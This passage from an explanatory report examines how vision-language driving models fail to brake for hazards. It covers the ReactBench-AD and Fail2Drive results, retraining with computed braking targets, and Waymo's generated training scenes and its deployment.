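The planned speed depended mainly on how fast the car had been going. Removing the record of the car's recent motion changed the planned distance roughly ten times as much as blanking out the cameras. In another test, turning a stopped vehicle sideways across the lane raised the share of explanations that called for a stop from 10 to 99 percent, but changed the planned distance by only 0.41 metres. Driving recordings probably encourage this reliance on recent speed. Careful drivers seldom approach a stationary obstacle fast enough to need hard braking,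 so a car's recent speed usually predicts its motion over the next few seconds well.

Cercola and colleagues corrected the path without retraining by adding, at each decoder step, a penalty for hitting the obstacle. Given the obstacle's exact position, this method reduced the share of colliding plans from 58 to 14.5 percent. The penalty works much like those in a conventional planner, and it too depends on the system correctly identifying something in the car's path as an obstacle.

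Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026), in *ReactBench-AD*, found similar weaknesses in six models. They edited pedestrians and stationary cars into real driving scenes, half a second to two seconds ahead of the car. Even in the best case, 62 percent of the plans were unsafe. Successive training stages raised one model, ReCogDrive, from 84 to 91 on ordinary driving but weakened its response to hazards. At low speeds, seeing a stationary car two seconds ahead made 10 percent more of its plans safe after the first stage, but only 3 percent more after the last. A different decoder may explain part of the change, but training on uneventful driving can apparently weaken useful behaviour.

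Reinforcement learning could not easily fix this because the feedback was too sparse. The method learns from differences in score between plans, so it learns nothing if every plan hits the pedestrian and gets the same score. The researchers generated 32 plans for each of 300 dangerous scenes. Scores differed in only 26 percent of the scenes, and training would have strengthened a safe plan in only about 1 percent of the scenes.

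They therefore calculated the correct response themselves. For a car travelling at speed *v*₀, with a distance Δ*s* to a point 1 metre before the object, the target path brakes at

*a* = min(*v*₀² / (2Δ*s*), 8 m/s²).

After a short retraining of the decoder alone, the model avoided far more of the inserted hazards. Seeing the object now raised the share of safe plans by 41 percentage points, compared with 0.5 before retraining. The increase was 28 points for animals, which the new examples did not include. The model's score on ordinary driving hardly changed. In unedited images of a stopped vehicle ahead, with only the car's recorded speed altered, retraining raised the share of safe plans from 7 to 54 percent.

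This is the best evidence in these studies that general knowledge can compensate for missing driving data. The model needed examples of hard braking, but not of every animal. Theodoridis and colleagues conclude that developers can cover the few behaviours that emergencies require, even if they cannot cover every emergency. Their conclusion is persuasive for obstacles, where braking is nearly always right. However, the test scored only single four-second plans, and the retrained model still failed in many scenes.

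### Results by kind of rarity

*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) comes closest to separating the kinds of rarity. The researchers built 100 pairs of routes in a driving simulator. Both routes in a pair have the same location and traffic, but one contains something unfamiliar. The percentages in the table are average falls in a combined score for four models. Only one of these, SimLingo, is built on a vision-language model.

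| Kind of rarity | Closest test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Novel object | Unfamiliar things that call for slowing, such as animals | Score falls by 7% |
| Novel object or unusual configuration | Unfamiliar obstacles or layouts to steer around | Score falls by 34% |
| Mostly unusual configuration | Situations that need a new behaviour, such as waiting at a fully blocked road | Score falls by 54% |
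| Rule ambiguity | Officers and road closures in Waymo's dataset | No separate score |
| Post-crash behaviour | None | Untested |

Unfamiliar situations did little harm when the car only had to slow down, as it would for a pedestrian, and much more when it had to do something it had rarely practised. SimLingo followed this pattern, colliding in 87 percent of runs with a group of pedestrians walking along its lane. Its explanations in those runs often mentioned a car or cyclist that was not there. Its overall score fell by 23 percent, compared with 15 and 17 percent for two strong models without a language model, though it did better than one of those two when a construction site lacked its usual warning sign. The simulator's images are fairly crude, and the models had trained on a small set of simulated objects, so real cars may generalise better.

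Waymo's dataset includes rule conflicts, and raters deduct points for illegal paths. But scenes with officers are grouped under construction, so a model's score does not show how it handles them. The published selection criteria do not mention school buses. Each score also covers only five seconds, which is too short to test whether a car stays stopped for a bus that takes a minute to load, or retains an officer's signal for long enough.

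The results don't cover post-crash behaviour, partly because of how the tests work. NVIDIA's simulation ends at the first close encounter. The other tests count a collision as a failure but don't assess what the model does next, so a model could rank first on every test and still drag a person after a crash.

### Scenes that nobody recorded

Developers can also use general knowledge to generate training and test scenes. Waymo (2026) describes a "world model" built on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind system trained on a very large and varied set of videos. Engineers can describe a scene in words, rearrange the road and traffic, or convert an ordinary dashcam video. The model produces matching camera images and lidar readings and responds to the simulated car's movements. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant, a wrong-way truck blocking the road and a cul-de-sac under floodwater.

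Generating scenes reduces dependence on what a fleet happens to encounter, but someone still has to request the right ones. Cruise's staff had dismissed a crash like the one in San Francisco as an "insane hypothetical", and access to a generator would not have corrected that judgement. Engineers could vary scenes at random, but they would need a way to pick out those that are both plausible and dangerous.

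The lidar readings in a generated scene may also be wrong. Internet videos show what a flood looks like, but they contain no lidar readings. Waymo taught the model to produce these in later training, presumably from its own recordings. If those recordings include few chains or deep pools, the generated readings are partly guesswork, and a car trained on them could learn to rely on reflections that a real sensor would not receive.

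A generated scene also doesn't come with the correct response. Theodoridis and colleagues could calculate one because the car only had to stop before an object. No formula gives the correct response to water of unknown depth, a fire engine behind a stopped school bus or a person who may be under the car. Waymo judges simulated driving with an automated "Critic" and verifiable feedback. A simulator can easily verify a collision, but someone must decide which duty comes first before it can evaluate a conflict between rules.

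A company can generate scenes of a hazard that its cars still fail to handle. Waymo published its generated scene of a flooded cul-de-sac in February 2026, about two months before its car entered the flood in San Antonio. The company has not disclosed whether it had trained that car's software on generated floods.

### Use in cars on the road

Waymo is the clearest example of a driverless service that uses a vision-language model. Tesla and Wayve describe similar components, but none of the three companies' descriptions show how often the language part changes what a car does.

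Waymo warns against relying too heavily on such models. Its head of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that even the best models still hallucinate, and that a car cannot "hit refresh" after a mistake. Waymo has a commercial interest in this argument because its rivals rely more on single end-to-end systems, but the braking failures in Alpamayo 1.5 give the argument some support.

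Waymo's low crash rates reflect its whole system, including lidar, maps and remote staff, so they cannot show what the vision-language model contributes. The repeated failures of 2026 are equally hard to interpret. Waymo had publicly described the model by December 2025, but a month later the car on East Oltorf Street still relied on a person to judge whether a school bus's signals were active, a question such a model should help answer. The model may have been uncertain or wrong, or the car's software may not have used it for this decision. Waymo could find out by replaying such failures with the model on and off, but it has published no such comparison.
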